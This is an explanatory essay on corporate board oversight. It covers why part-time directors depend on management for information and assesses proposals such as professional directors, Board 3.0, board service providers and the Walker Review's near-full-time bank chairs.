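# Professional directors, Board 3.0 and board staff as remedies for thin oversight

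## Why part-time boards know little about the companies they oversee

A company's shareholders elect a small board of directors to oversee the managers who run it. The board appoints and can dismiss the chief executive, sets top executives' pay, and approves the accounts and any large merger. Nearly all directors of large US companies are now outside directors, who are not company employees. Most also count as independent, meaning that they have no material business ties to the company either. Outside directors work part-time and learn most of what they know about the company from the managers they oversee.

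Scholars and investors have proposed several remedies for part-time directors' limited knowledge of their companies. One is the professional director, whose main occupation is serving as an outside director, usually on several boards. *Board 3.0* (Gilson and Gordon, 2019) proposes adding a few well-informed, highly paid directors with their own analysts to an otherwise ordinary board. A third remedy is staff or advisers who answer to the board and not to management. The problem arises at banks and manufacturers, and also at the companies that train the most capable AI models, whose directors have to judge a product's safety as well as its profitability.

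### How a board gets its information

Most US boards have eight to 12 directors and three or four committees, according to Jones (2025), in *Board Practices and Composition in the Russell 3000 and S&P 500*. The committees, which typically have about four members each, do much of the detailed work. The audit committee reviews the outside auditors' work and hears from the company's internal auditors. The compensation committee decides executive pay, usually with help from consultants. The nominating and governance committee looks for new directors and assesses the board's performance. Someone other than the chief executive chairs the board at 61% of the companies in the S&P 500, an index of large US companies, and the chief executive chairs it at the rest, according to Anderson, Thornton and Daum (2025), in *2025 U.S. Board Index*.

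The corporate secretary, a company employee, is mainly responsible for deciding what directors will discuss, weeks before they meet. Governance Intelligence's *Directors are drowning in board papers but governance teams are fighting back* (2026) reports that the secretary prepares the board's agenda at 59% of organisations. One secretary told researchers for the Society for Corporate Governance, a professional body: "Nothing gets on the agenda unless I, as the corporate secretary, put it there." Secretaries do consult others. Business Law Today's *10 Tips for Agenda Shaping* advises them to preview the agenda with the chair, but it treats the chief executive and the general counsel as essential in driving it. It also gives the heads of human resources and executive compensation significant roles in the compensation committee's agenda, so executives help decide which questions about executive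 pay the committee takes up.

Managers also supply most of the content of board papers, and Business Law Today's *10 Tips for Corporate Board Materials* leaves it to management to confirm that the papers are accurate and include bad news as well as good. Directors may receive 300 to more than 500 pages for one round of board and committee meetings. Morrison's *Directors Want Less Volume, More Insight* (2026) reports that half of organisations have heard from directors that the papers are too long, and more than a fifth have heard that they neglect strategy. NACD, the US National Association of Corporate Directors, found that only 13% of directors rate their papers "extremely effective". Gearing-Bell, a manager at the British firm Law Debenture, summarised research on 1,676 organisations in which the average set of papers had grown by 27% since 2019, to 220 pages, with more "poor" or "weak"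 sets than "good" ones.

A director can therefore read for days and still see only what managers chose to show the board. This can happen even when managers are hiding nothing, because they write according to their own view of what matters.

### From the advisory board to the monitoring board

Boards of the 1950s and 1960s hardly tried to check managers. Gordon (2007), in *The Rise of Independent Directors in the United States, 1950-2005*, describes a board made up of the company's own senior officers, its banker, its outside lawyer and a few nominally independent people whom the chief executive had picked. This advisory board counseled the chief executive, who had to trust its members enough to confide in them. The directors also had no agreed standard for judging him. In a 1961 survey of 1,700 executives, about 83% thought it unethical for executives to act in the interests of shareholders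 alone. Gilson and Gordon observe that advisory directors who disagreed with management tended to resign rather than act.

The bankruptcy of the Penn Central railroad in 1970 was one of three failures that discredited the model. Investors had regarded the railroad as one of the safest companies, and its directors had little idea it was in trouble. In the two years before the collapse, they approved more than $100 million in dividends while debts mounted. A director who had joined shortly before the collapse said of his colleagues, "They took their fees and they didn't do anything."

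The merger wave of the 1960s did its damage more slowly. Managers bought unrelated businesses until their conglomerates were too unwieldy to manage, and directors did not restrain them. Gilson and Gordon argue that in many cases directors seemed unaware that the gain in earnings came mainly from accounting conventions.

Then the Watergate investigation turned up illegal campaign contributions and probable bribes to foreign officials, which the press and regulators called "questionable payments". More than 50 public companies faced prosecution or action by the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the US markets regulator, and another 400 confessed under threat of the same. Senior officers had often known about the payments, but outside directors had not. The Delaware Supreme Court had held in 1963 that directors with no cause for suspicion had no duty to set up a system for detecting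 wrongdoing.

The replacement was the monitoring board, which the law professor Melvin Eisenberg set out in a 1976 book. Its main task is to oversee managers on the shareholders' behalf, so its members should be independent of management. Audit committees spread first, from 19% of manufacturing companies in 1967 to 93% in 1977. Gordon estimates that the share of independent directors rose from roughly 20% in 1950 to 75% in 2005, based on studies with differing samples and definitions. He suspects that the early figure is too high, which would make the real increase larger. Managers came to accept independent directors partly to protect themselves, because Delaware's courts were more likely to uphold a defence against a hostile takeover if independent directors had approved it. After the accounting frauds at Enron and WorldCom, Congress required public companies to have only independent directors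 on their audit committees.

Studies have found no clear link between the share of independent directors and how well a company performs. Gordon thinks comparisons between companies miss the effect, because independent boards pushed companies across the whole economy to serve shareholders, and rivals with old-style boards had to follow. He also cites evidence that independent directors do better at controlling financial fraud. These findings also fit another reading, that the reforms changed whom directors were loyal to but did much less to improve what they knew. A director who was also the company's banker had conflicts of interest, but he knew something about the company.

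### The three gaps

Gilson and Gordon's diagnosis of the monitoring board is that its directors are "thinly informed, under-resourced, and boundedly motivated".

Directors know little about their companies because they have few hours and get their information mainly from management. Boards typically meet every two months, and management largely shapes the agenda and papers. Sikora (2025), drawing on an NACD survey, reports in *2025 Inside the Public Company Boardroom* that independent directors now give more than 300 hours a year to a board, up from fewer than 250 a decade ago. That is seven to eight working weeks, and such counts can include travel. Regulatory matters also take up some of the time. Gilson and Gordon recall a board retreat at which the company's general counsel handed round a year's agendas with the time for regulatory matters blocked out, and everyone could see how little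 remained for strategy.

Part-time boards are under-resourced because no one works for them on the questions that matter most to the business. An audit committee has outside auditors to examine the books and an internal audit department that reports to it. But a director who doubts the company's plan for a new market can question the managers who drew it up, and has no equivalent help and no easy way to commission a critical study of it.

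Directors' careers and pay give them too little motivation. The typical director of a large company is retired or near the end of a distinguished career elsewhere, and is drawn to the job partly because it is part-time. In Spencer Stuart's *2026 S&P 500 New Director Snapshot* (2026), 54% of new directors are retired, and the average age of sitting independent directors is 63.8. Because these directors have little to gain and could damage their reputations, Gilson and Gordon expect them to be careful about compliance and timid about business risk, including the risk of backing managers in an unpopular strategy.

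Directors at S&P 500 companies received an average of $336,352 in 2025, Anderson and colleagues report, or about $1,100 an hour for 300 hours of work, so Gilson and Gordon's claim that directors' pay is not high needs qualifying. It remains true, though, that pay barely depends on how well a director does the job. Shares make up 59% of it, so directors gain when the share price rises, but excellent oversight one year does not bring a larger award the next.

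### What the growth of JPMorgan shows

Gilson and Gordon think the gaps have widened because companies outgrew the model. They compare J.P. Morgan & Co. in 1976, the year Eisenberg's book came out, with JPMorgan Chase in 2017.

| | 1976 | 2017 | Multiple |
|---|---|---|---|
| Net revenue | $1.8 billion | $99.6 billion | about 55 |
| Employees | 9,662 | 252,539 | about 26 |
| Countries | 16 | 60 | 3.75 |

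Over roughly the same period the board shrank from 24 directors in 1975 to 11 or 12 by 2002, because the prevailing view was that small boards monitor best. At the survey average of 300 hours each, 11 outside directors work a total of 3,300 hours a year, less than two full-time employees would. In 2012 JPMorgan Chase lost $6.2 billion on the "London Whale" trades, which it had described as hedges.

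The comparison has limits. Much of the growth came from mergers. The bank of 2017 combines J.P. Morgan with Chase Manhattan, Chemical Bank, Manufacturers Hanover, Bank One and others, which had their own boards in 1976. The revenue figures are also not adjusted for inflation. Consumer prices roughly quadrupled over the period, so the real increase is closer to thirteenfold. Nor do the figures measure how well the bank was overseen, and it came through the financial crisis of 2008 better than many competitors. Still, the bank grew enormously, and the hours available for overseeing it cannot have kept pace.

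The obvious remedies all have drawbacks. A much larger board deliberates badly. More committees spread the work, but each then knows only its own area. Longer hours would call for higher pay, and highly paid directors have a reason not to offend the managers who helped choose them.

### Why directors watch the share price

Directors who know little about a company still have to decide whether its chief executive is doing well, so they use the share price. Gilson and Gordon think this is sensible given how little the directors know. Directors know that managers control the information they receive, and that outside analysts may have thought harder about the company than they have. The share price reflects what those analysts find, is updated daily, and can be compared with competitors' prices.

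The share price is an unreliable guide for directors when investors lack important information. A company may keep a plan secret so that competitors cannot copy it, and investors cannot value a plan they have not seen. If the share price is low as a result, an activist hedge fund (an investor that buys a stake to press for changes) may campaign to replace some of the directors. Managers will say that the market is short-sighted. They may be right, or they may be too attached to their own long-term strategy. Directors who depend on managers for information cannot tell which, and the large investors whose votes decide the contest know this.

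Even this imperfect signal took decades to develop. In Gordon's account, share prices became more informative after 1950 because the SEC made companies disclose results by line of business and explain them, accounting bodies tightened their standards, and more analysts, with better computers, studied the results. This helped make independent directors workable, because their lack of inside knowledge mattered less.

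No such apparatus exists for product safety. Some industries, including aviation, publish accident records, but no general rule makes companies report near misses and failed tests in a common form, and no market turns such reports into a figure that directors can compare with a competitor's. The share price is a poor substitute because it reflects an accident only to the extent that investors foresee it and expect the company to bear the cost. A long run without accidents could be due to either care or luck. Similarly, directors could not have detected the bribes in the questionable payments cases from the share price, and it took a prosecutor to uncover them. Directors who want to know whether a chemical plant or an AI model is safe have little information beyond the papers management gives them.

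Professional directors are the remedy that most directly addresses motivation, because they earn their living from directorships that they keep only while investors approve of their work. Board staff and advisers supply the missing resources, including people who can write papers independently of management. Board 3.0 addresses the information gap by giving a few directors the standing task of questioning managers about strategy and operations, although Gilson and Gordon meant the whole package, including its analysts and long-term share awards, to improve motivation, resources and information together. They may have been right to combine them. Higher pay does little to help motivated directors who have nobody to check figures for them, and directors who are unwilling to challenge management will not act on their staff's memos.

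## Full-time professional directors chosen by investors

In 1991 two law professors, Ronald Gilson and Reinier Kraakman, argued in *Reinventing the Outside Director* that institutional investors should recruit and nominate their own directors, and use their votes to build up a corps of professional directors. Institutional investors are pension funds, mutual fund groups and similar organisations that hold shares on behalf of savers. Gilson and Gordon describe them as the majority owners of most large US public companies today, so together they have enough votes to elect the directors they choose.

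### Who directors depend on for their seats

A director with no business ties to a company can still owe their seat to its chief executive. An *Economist* column republished in *CFO* magazine gives examples. Under Michael Eisner, Disney's board at one time included his architect and a former head of a school his children attended. At Bank of America, a director who criticised the chief executive's pay in 2000 lost her seat.

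Exchange rules now reserve the nominating committee for independent directors, but Stevelman and Haan (2019), in *Board Governance for the Twenty-First Century*, doubt that this ended the chief executive's influence over nominations. They report a widespread understanding that committees invite the chief executive to vet candidates or even give him a veto, while committee charters often leave his role vague. They concede that the data are poor, because committee members and search firms have little reason to disclose that they consulted him. It is therefore hard to know how often a chief executive keeps an awkward candidate off the board.

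Gilson and Kraakman wanted directors to depend on institutional investors. The institutions would look for capable people willing to make directorships their main occupation, and would nominate them at companies whose shares the institutions hold. Shareholders would then elect them in the usual way. The company would presumably pay their fees, as it does for its other directors, because an institution that paid would bear the whole cost of a benefit it shared with every other shareholder. At the end of each term, the institutions would review each director's record and decide whether to nominate her again.

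Gilson and Gordon later summed up the design as making directors "dependent on shareholders to keep jobs designed to be attractive". The job has to be attractive for directors to fear losing it. Suppose a director sits on six boards and earns the 2025 S&P 500 average of $336,352 on each, or about $2 million in all. She would lose a sixth of that income if a chief executive she had offended found a way to remove her, but she could lose all of it if she disappointed institutions that hold shares in all six companies.

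This dependence has a drawback. Fund managers are agents for the savers whose money they invest, and a director who needs the managers' support will care about whatever they measure. If they judge her mainly by the share price, she will watch it as closely as part-time directors do now.

### How many hours each company would get

How much such a director could learn about a company depends on how many other boards she serves on. A full-time job is about 2,000 hours a year, or 50 weeks of 40 hours. Ordinary independent directors now report spending a little over 300 hours a year on each board.

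| Boards | Hours per company | Multiple of an ordinary director's 300 hours | Income at average pay |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2,000 | 6.7 | $0.3 million |
| 2 | 1,000 | 3.3 | $0.7 million |
| 3 | 667 | 2.2 | $1.0 million |
| 4 | 500 | 1.7 | $1.3 million |
| 6 | 333 | 1.1 | $2.0 million |
| 8 | 250 | 0.8 | $2.7 million |

A full-time director with six boards could give each company about 333 hours a year, only 33 more than an ordinary director, or about four working days. The actual gain would be smaller, because some of the director's 2,000 hours must go on training, meeting the institutions and learning the business of each new company. If those take a tenth of the year, each company gets 300 hours, the same as from an ordinary director. A decade ago, ordinary directors gave fewer than 250 hours, so a full-time director with six boards could have offered a third more.

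She also can't always give each company the average number of hours. If one of the six faces a hostile takeover and needs 600 hours, the other five get 280 each. Several companies may also need her in the same month, because many close their accounts at the same time of year.

Full-time directors have advantages besides more time. A person who sits on several audit committees sees how different companies handle the same problem, and she has no company of her own to run. But US antitrust law restricts serving on the boards of competitors. A director cannot take what she learns at one airline to the board of its main rival, and her six boards may be in six unrelated industries.

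The proposal's two aims therefore conflict. A director with many boards can risk annoying any one chief executive, but she has little time for each company. With only two boards, she can give each of them 1,000 hours, but losing one seat halves her income. Companies could pay more per seat to make up for the smaller number, but she would then lose more money with each seat. Having fewer boards per director also means that more directors are needed. Two professional directors at every S&P 500 company would fill 1,000 seats, which takes about 170 people at six boards each or 500 people at two. Some banks have gone further, with chairs who work nearly full time for one company.

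Ira Millstein, a corporate lawyer, was an early opponent of full-time professional directors. In *The Professional Board*, Millstein (1995) wanted directors to act like professionals, with proper pay, high standards and enough time, and thought a serving chief executive should join at most one other board. Yet he dismissed the idea of a "cadre of persons whose only function is to serve on corporate boards". He argued only briefly against it, but the rest of his article suggests his reasons. He wanted boards to look for leaders in universities, foundations, government and the upper ranks of other companies, who bring knowledge from their own work. He also thought a board could never know a business as intimately as its managers do. On that view, more hours would help only if directors used them to insist on better information.

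### Pozen's smaller board of industry experts

Robert Pozen, who spent much of his career in the mutual fund industry, thought boards had too many members and too few experts. His Brookings paper, *The Case for Professional Corporate Boards*, begins with the financial crisis. In 2008 the federal government had to rescue many of the largest financial institutions, even though all of them complied with the board and audit rules that Congress had tightened after Enron. Most of their directors were independent, and their auditors' reports for 2007 showed no material weaknesses. At Citigroup, only one independent director had ever worked for a financial services firm, and he was running a large entertainment company at the time.

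Pozen proposed a board with six independent directors, compared with an average of almost 11 members on S&P 500 boards in 2009. He cited evidence from psychology that people in groups of ten or more tend to leave the work to others ("social loafing") and that groups of six or seven make better decisions. Three directors would chair the audit, compensation and nominating committees, and the other three would each sit on two committees. One director would be a generalist, another would be an accounting expert, and the rest would know the company's main line of business.

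Professional directors would mostly be retired executives, because anyone still working in the industry is probably employed by a competitor. Pozen would therefore abolish mandatory retirement at 70 or 72, because he says boards use it to avoid judging directors one by one. He writes that some directors do excellent work at 75, while others sleep through meetings at 65.

Each director would spend at least two days a month on company business, attend six full-day board meetings a year and serve on no more than two public company boards. Pozen describes the audit committee chair of a large Canadian company who began visiting its offices a few days a month. He soon knew its financial problems well and made sure they all reached the committee. Another director, at a technology company, had to step in as temporary chief executive and told Pozen after three months, "I thought I knew a lot about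 the company, but boy was I wrong."

Pozen's two days a month and six meetings come to 30 days a year, or 240 hours at eight hours a day, which is less than ordinary directors now report. But he also says his directors would work roughly twice the hours of the average director, so he may not be counting reading time in the 30 days. Even at twice today's average, six directors would work 3,600 hours a year in total, only slightly more than the 3,300 hours of 11 ordinary outside directors. Each director would know much more, though, and less of the board's time would go to members reading the same material.

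Smaller boards also limit the cost. Pozen suggested pay of about $400,000 when the S&P 500 average was $213,000. Six directors would cost $2.4 million, compared with $2.1 million to $2.3 million for ten or 11 ordinary ones. Average pay has since risen, so $400,000 is now only a fifth above it, and keeping Pozen's ratio would take about $630,000 per director. He proposed paying three-quarters of directors' pay in shares or options that vest over four years, and requiring directors to keep at least half of the shares until they left the board.

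Pozen expected critics to say that directors who know more face more lawsuits. He answered that an audit committee chair is personally liable for misleading accounts under federal securities law only if she knew of the falsehoods or recklessly ignored them, and that courts defer to independent directors who have studied a question carefully. This is reassuring about honest mistakes, but a director who visits the company every month will find it harder to persuade a court that she did not know about a problem.

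Another likely complaint was that such directors would start running the company. In Pozen's example of where to draw the line, members of the compensation committee could talk to managers and personnel staff about how employees see the pay plans, but could not discuss any individual employee's pay or performance.

Pozen's board would have more industry expertise than Gilson and Kraakman's directors could offer across six different industries, but his proposal does much less to change who chooses the board. He thought bank regulators might force the model on some banks, and says they had already pressed Citigroup and others to replace generalists with retired bankers. Activist shareholders might demand it at a struggling company, or a few confident chief executives might try it. A chief executive who introduces the model may also influence who gets the seats, and retired executives from the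 same industry may share his assumptions about how to run the company.

### Hiring a firm to be the board

Law professors Stephen Bainbridge, in Los Angeles, and Todd Henderson, in Chicago, would let shareholders elect a firm as the company's entire board. They call such a firm a board service provider in *Boards-R-Us* (Henderson and Bainbridge, 2013), and they developed the idea in a 2018 book, *Outsourcing the Board*. In their summary of the article for the Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance (2013), they trace managers' power over boards mainly to the weakness of individual directors and the gap between what directors and managers know. Today's directors are "sole proprietors", each selling a small amount of time. According to the *Economist* column, no company would buy legal services or management advice on those terms.

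The provider would charge a basic annual fee. When the board had to make a decision, the chief executive would meet a contact at the provider, who would call on its specialists in finance, law, technology or other relevant fields. The provider could train its staff and use what it learned from other clients. Its reputation would be at stake in every decision, and investors could compare the results of companies that used different providers. Shareholders could replace a poor provider with a rival.

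Gilson and Gordon share the diagnosis but fear that outsourcing the board would replace one agency problem, in which someone who acts for others has reasons to serve himself, with another. Outside auditors already check managers on behalf of shareholders, and managers in practice choose them. At Arthur Andersen, Enron's auditor, the national office could only advise on accounting disputes with clients. The regional partner decided them, and his pay depended on keeping the client. Some clients also paid their auditing firms more for consulting than for auditing. Gilson and Gordon expect managers to choose the board provider too, and the pay of the provider's staff to depend on the firm's success. They think the result would be worse than with auditors. One reason to agree is that auditors who go easy on managers still have a board above them, while a board has only the shareholders above it.

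Bainbridge and Henderson call their proposal neutral on who should control the company, and they write that a provider could also be used to increase managers' power. This supports Gilson and Gordon's worry. Whether a provider would be a better overseer than a part-time board depends on who hires it, and moving to a firm does not by itself change who does the hiring.

Stevelman and Haan welcome the idea of making board service a profession people could train for, but they have objections, most of them legal. Directors owe the company and its shareholders legal duties of care and loyalty, known as fiduciary duties. Courts judge whether directors took enough care by how they reached a decision, including how many meetings they held, what they read, and whether they were right to trust their experts. If a provider were the sole director, the real discussion would take place inside another firm,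 among employees who owe their duties to that firm. Because those employees would not be directors, they could not sit on the audit, compensation and nominating committees that exchanges and federal law require. A provider would also find it hard to serve competing companies, where its industry knowledge would be most valuable.

Stevelman and Haan also object on grounds of cost. Disney paid its whole board about $3.5 million in 2017, and they assume that a provider could not reasonably charge much more, so it would need many clients as large as Disney to become even a mid-sized professional firm. The objection is weaker than it looks, because if each of the provider's professionals cost it $350,000 a year including overheads, Disney's fee would pay for ten of them. They would work about 20,000 hours a year, six times what 11 part-time directors provide. They would probably be less distinguished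 than Disney's directors, but they would have far more time to check the figures.

The danger of concentration is harder to answer. Starting such a firm would be expensive, so a few providers might end up governing most large companies. Each provider would also need its own board, and if it hired another provider to fill that role, someone would have to oversee the second firm. Stevelman and Haan call this the "Russian nesting dolls problem", and report that one of the proposal's two authors acknowledged the risk of "infinite regress" at a 2018 conference.

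Henderson responds to the complaint that boards should consist of people in the University of Chicago Law School's *Replacing the Board*. He calls it a myth that board service providers (BSPs) would not: "Our BSPs would be composed of human beings, just like the current board." He adds that these people could cooperate in ways that separate directors cannot. This is true, but it does not settle to whom they would owe their duties.

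The reply on liability is stronger. In *Boards-R-Us*, Bainbridge and Henderson argue that courts hesitate to hold directors liable because they are amateurs with limited wealth who face enormous potential claims. Judges might be more willing to rule against a professional firm, which would give directors' duties more force. But Stevelman and Haan point out that when shareholders sue on the company's behalf, impartial directors can sometimes have the case dismissed. A provider that was itself the defendant could not claim to be impartial, so the company might be unable to end even weak lawsuits.

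The *Economist* column suggests a compromise in which the provider fills most of the seats and individuals fill the rest, so that large shareholders could still nominate someone. It also points out that consulting firms routinely handle conflicts between rival clients. According to Stevelman and Haan, Bainbridge and Henderson themselves have concluded that a board mixing individuals with a provider would probably not work.

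Companies could not adopt the model until states changed their laws, including Delaware's rule that directors must be natural persons. A company would then probably have to amend its charter, which requires the existing directors to propose their own replacement and a majority of all outstanding shares to approve it. Stevelman and Haan observed in 2019 that only law professors were calling for the change, and that no empirical evidence supported the promised gains in efficiency.

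### A clearinghouse for bailed-out companies

The financial crisis made the US government a large shareholder that had to choose directors. By June 2009 the government had put more than $50 billion into General Motors and become its majority owner. It had also given $83 billion to the insurer AIG and hundreds of billions to banks. The White House had dismissed General Motors' chief executive, the Treasury had reportedly told the company to hire a search firm to find new directors, and government-appointed trustees had nominated six directors at AIG.

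Kraakman and Gilson (2009), in *The Directors Guild*, a *New York Times* op-ed, argued that government officials had no experience choosing directors and that the usual sources of candidates were unsuitable. Serving chief executives have little time to spare and may be too close in outlook to the managers they would judge. A company in crisis needs even more of its directors' time, and these directors would also face political pressure. Directors owe their legal duties to the company and its shareholders, whoever appoints them. General Motors' directors were supposed to make sure it built cars that customers wanted, even if members of Congress wanted to save plants in their districts. The trustees and search firms worked for the government, so Kraakman and Gilson expected them to favour candidates who would put the government's interests first.

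They proposed an independent, nonprofit clearinghouse to recruit and screen professional directors. The government would set it up with large institutional investors, such as public pension funds or the fund managers Vanguard and Fidelity. Graduate students at Harvard Business School were already studying what form it might take. The directors it found would protect companies from political meddling and reassure private investors, who had no experience of investing alongside the government.

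The clearinghouse would have made the 1991 proposal easier to carry out, because one shared body could search for candidates and keep records on them for many companies at once. It would also have had a client with the votes to elect its candidates. But Kraakman and Gilson did not explain who would pay for it or what would happen if the Treasury rejected its choices. The clearinghouse was also meant to be independent of the government, which would help create it, so its independence would depend heavily on how much control the private investors had. Above all, the plan relied on an owner that had already taken on the job of choosing directors, and most large companies have no such owner.

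### Why institutions have not nominated directors

Gilson and Gordon wrote in 2019 that institutions had kept calling for better directors since 1991 but were still reluctant to select them or actively influence the choice. They blame the way these investors make money. Most institutions have spread their money over very many companies and competed to charge the lowest fees. They have not become the "relational investors" that scholars hoped for in the early 1990s, who would hold large stakes for years and act as partners in the business.

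Fund managers have little financial incentive to find better directors themselves. Suppose a manager's clients own 5% of a company worth $20 billion, and a professional director makes the company 1% more valuable. The clients gain $10 million. If the manager charges 0.05% a year, its own income rises by $5,000 a year, which would not pay for finding the director, let alone for a contested election. Rival funds that hold the same shares gain as much without spending anything. Across 500 such companies the manager would earn an extra $2.5 million a year, enough to help fund a shared clearinghouse but too little to pay for close attention to each company. The 1% gain is an assumption, and a manager would have to commit the money before knowing whether it was right.

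According to Gilson and Gordon, the large fund managers examine the quality of the directors whom companies propose but have no interest in influencing particular business decisions. Voting on someone else's list takes little effort, but drawing up the list would make the institution answerable for its choices, and perhaps for what the directors then did.

Activist hedge funds have stronger reasons to act because they put a lot of money into a few companies. They recruit candidates, often people with no connection to the fund, and many campaigns end in a settlement that gives one or more of them board seats. Investors now find directors and get them elected against managers' wishes, which is the part of Gilson and Kraakman's scheme that has become common practice. But an activist chooses companies that appear to be doing badly and needs directors for that campaign, so it has no obvious reason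 to maintain a corps of them or to follow their work after it sells its shares.

Boards have moved part of the way towards Pozen's model. Directors now work longer hours for higher pay, and many new directors are retired. A retired executive with three or four directorships may already be a professional director in effect, but she usually lacks a group of investors who chose her, follow her work across all her boards and can end her career if she does it badly.

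## Bank chairs who work nearly full time

After the 2008 financial crisis, Britain tried to improve its bank boards by asking directors, especially chairs, to work longer hours. The chair of a British bank leads the board, while the chief executive runs the business. The reform was a trial of buying more director time at large companies, but a rough one, because every major bank faced the new expectations at once and regulators tightened capital rules in the same years.

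The plan came from David Walker, a City of London banker who later chaired Barclays. The prime minister asked him in February 2009 to review how British banks were governed, and he published a draft that July and a final version in November. In *A review of corporate governance in UK banks* (Walker, 2009), he argued that only the quality of their leadership could fully explain why banks with the same markets and regulators had fared so differently. He thought boards had failed mainly in their behaviour, with directors often approving executives' plans without testing them.

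### The time Walker asked for

Non-executive directors, as the British call outside directors, typically gave a major bank about 25 days a year before the crisis. Walker's draft proposed a minimum of 30 to 36 days for each of them, which many critics found too prescriptive, according to the law firm Mayer Brown. Norges Bank Investment Management, which invests Norway's oil wealth, saw no need to write a minimum into appointment letters. Others pointed out that serving chief executives and directors living abroad could not give much more time, so banks would lose their experience. Walker's final version asks for 30 to 36 days from "several" directors and lets the others agree on a lower figure, which their appointment letters must state.

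He conceded much less on the chair. He said the chair of a major bank should spend about two-thirds of a full working week on the role and put it ahead of any other business in an emergency. Chairs of smaller or simpler institutions could spend less time.

| Role at a major bank | Usual before the crisis | Walker's recommendation | Recommended hours a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Non-executive director | about 25 days | 30 to 36 days or more, for several directors | 240 to 288 |
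| Chair | half-time or less | about two-thirds of full time | about 1,330 |

The hours assume an eight-hour day and a 2,000-hour year. An ordinary non-executive gains only five to 11 days and still works fewer than the 300 hours that US directors now report. The chair gains at least 330 hours and works about five times as many hours as a colleague. So the British reform mostly tests whether one well-informed person can make up for a part-time board.

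Walker wanted so much of the chair's time because the chair controls much of what the other directors see. The chair sets the agenda and has to stop routine process from crowding out strategy, get accurate information to the other directors, help shape the bank's approach to risk, and talk to large shareholders. Above all, the chair has to judge the chief executive. Walker warned that a chief executive whom nobody can challenge becomes "a major source of risk", and he made the chair responsible for removing such a chief executive, with the board's support.

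Walker recommended a flat fee with no bonus, because a chair should lead the bank through good and bad years without worrying about this year's profit. He expected fees to rise, since chairs would have to give up other directorships. They would then have the same problem as professional directors who sit on few boards, with more to lose from any one seat. As a safeguard, Walker proposed that shareholders elect the chair every year. The Confederation of British Industry called this a "nuclear option" that would shift blame from the whole board to one person.

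Some people who wrote to Walker wanted banks to go further and appoint one or more full-time non-executive directors. He rejected the idea because he thought such a director would struggle to stay out of management, and that constant oversight would get in the way of executives carrying out an agreed strategy. The International Underwriting Association raised the same objection to a chair working two-thirds of full time, who might end up "almost acting in an executive capacity". Walker replied that the chair must not have an executive role, but he did not explain why someone at the bank for most of the week would find it easier to stay out of management than someone there all week.

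### Outside advice for the risk committee

The House of Lords Economic Affairs Committee had already made a related proposal. Corporate Law and Governance (2009), a legal blog, quotes its call for a risk committee of non-executives with relevant expertise, who would spend far more time on the bank than usual and receive higher pay and "suitable support".

Walker also recommended a separate risk committee. Audit committees were already overloaded and mostly reviewed past accounts, while the risk committee would look ahead at how much the bank could afford to lose. If the committee was confused or undecided about a new product, the bank should delay or drop it. The chief risk officer, who oversees risk across the bank, would report to the committee as well as to the chief executive or finance chief. Executives could not dismiss the risk officer without the board's agreement.

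Walker was softer on outside advice, recommending only that the risk committee be "attentive to the potential added value" of it. The audit and pay committees could already rely on outside auditors and consultants, but the risk committee had no equivalent. Walker thought an adviser could pick out the main issues, question what the executives had told the committee, and check whether the bank's stress tests covered a wide enough range of disasters. A stress test estimates how the bank would fare if, say, a whole market stopped trading. One chair told him that such advice was valuable because it contributed to "insomnia" in the committee.

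Walker gave several reasons for not making outside advice compulsory. A bank's risk strategy is highly confidential, and regular second-guessing by outsiders could undermine the chief risk officer. Good advisers are not always available, and a committee cannot hand its responsibility to a consultant. The best advice will often come from the bank's own risk staff, provided they are independent of the executives. These are fair points, but risk staff at some of the failed banks lacked that independence. Walker reported that business units had tended to resist risk officers, whom they saw as getting in the way of attractive deals.

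Walker was firmer about takeovers. He wanted the risk committee to oversee an appraisal before the board decided, drawing on independent advice where available, because the chief executive is often keen on the deal and the investment bank advising on it may receive its full fee only if it goes through.

### From recommendations to personal responsibility

Walker thought new laws would do little to change how people behave in a boardroom, and asked for legislation only on the disclosure of high pay. According to the law firm Cleary Gottlieb's *An analysis of the Walker Review of corporate governance in UK banks*, he proposed to put most of his recommendations into the Combined Code, a set of governance standards for listed companies. Companies must follow the code or explain why they have not. The Financial Reporting Council, which maintains the code, issued a revised version in 2010 as the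 UK Corporate Governance Code. The council went further than Walker by asking every director of a large listed company to stand for election each year.

Supervisors had more power over banks than the code did, because they could refuse to approve a director. Walker wanted the Financial Services Authority, then the regulator, to bring in retired senior bankers to question candidates for the boards of the largest banks. He also wanted it to review the balance of the whole board and the training and advice available to directors.

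The bigger change came in 2016 with the Senior Managers Regime. Regulators must now approve a bank's chair and the non-executives who chair its main committees, and a written statement sets out what each of them is responsible for. If the bank breaks the rules in one of those areas, regulators can penalise the person responsible for failing to take reasonable steps to prevent it. Ordinary non-executives do not need this approval, though they must follow conduct rules. Not knowing about a problem now protects a chair less than it did, because the chair may have to show what they did to look for it, which is hard for someone who rarely visited the bank.

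Regulators began to relax the regime in 2026. A bank that unexpectedly lost a senior manager used to have 12 weeks to get a replacement approved. It now has 12 weeks to apply for approval, and the candidate can do the job while waiting, according to the law firm Birketts' *What the reforms to the Senior Managers and Certification Regime mean* (2026). This makes it easier to replace a chair who resigns suddenly, but the replacement may lead the board for longer before regulators decide whether they are fit to. The topics listed in the Financial Conduct Authority's *Senior Managers and Certification Regime review* (2026) include criminal record checks, references and responsibility statements, but not how much time a chair should give to the job.

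More changes are due. The UK government's *Reforming the Senior Managers & Certification Regime* (2026) includes shorter deadlines for regulators to decide on applications. The consultancy Forvis Mazars' *Senior Managers and Certification Regime review* (2026) expects the later legislation to repeal detailed legal requirements for the responsibility statements, as part of a plan to halve the regime's burden. Those statements tell a chair what they must answer for, so the amount of detail regulators keep in their own rules will matter more than the speed of approvals.

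### Why hours are hard to link to safety

Walker's observations cover a small number of banks, and they give little support to the idea that failed boards simply lacked expertise. Pozen had blamed a shortage of bankers among Citigroup's directors. But several of the British banks that got into serious trouble had directors with substantial experience of finance. Walker suspected that their less experienced colleagues had been too reassured by their presence. A director who voiced doubts risked looking disloyal, and other directors could take silence for agreement.

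Walker also noticed that banks whose former chief executive had become chair seemed to do relatively well, both in the crisis and over a longer period. The governance code discouraged such appointments on grounds of independence. A former chief executive knows which numbers to distrust and which managers tend to play down bad news, which would explain the pattern if knowledge of the particular bank is what makes a chair effective. Walker gave no figures, though, and the banks may have done well before the appointments, since successful chief executives are more likely than failed ones to become chair.

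A simple comparison of directors' hours with bank losses would also be misleading. Many non-executives worked far more than their usual 25 days in 2008 and 2009 because their banks were in danger, so the hardest-working directors would appear at the worst banks. A fair test would measure hours before the trouble began, or compare banks that had to increase their chairs' time with similar banks that did not. Britain's reform doesn't allow the second comparison because it covered all the major banks.

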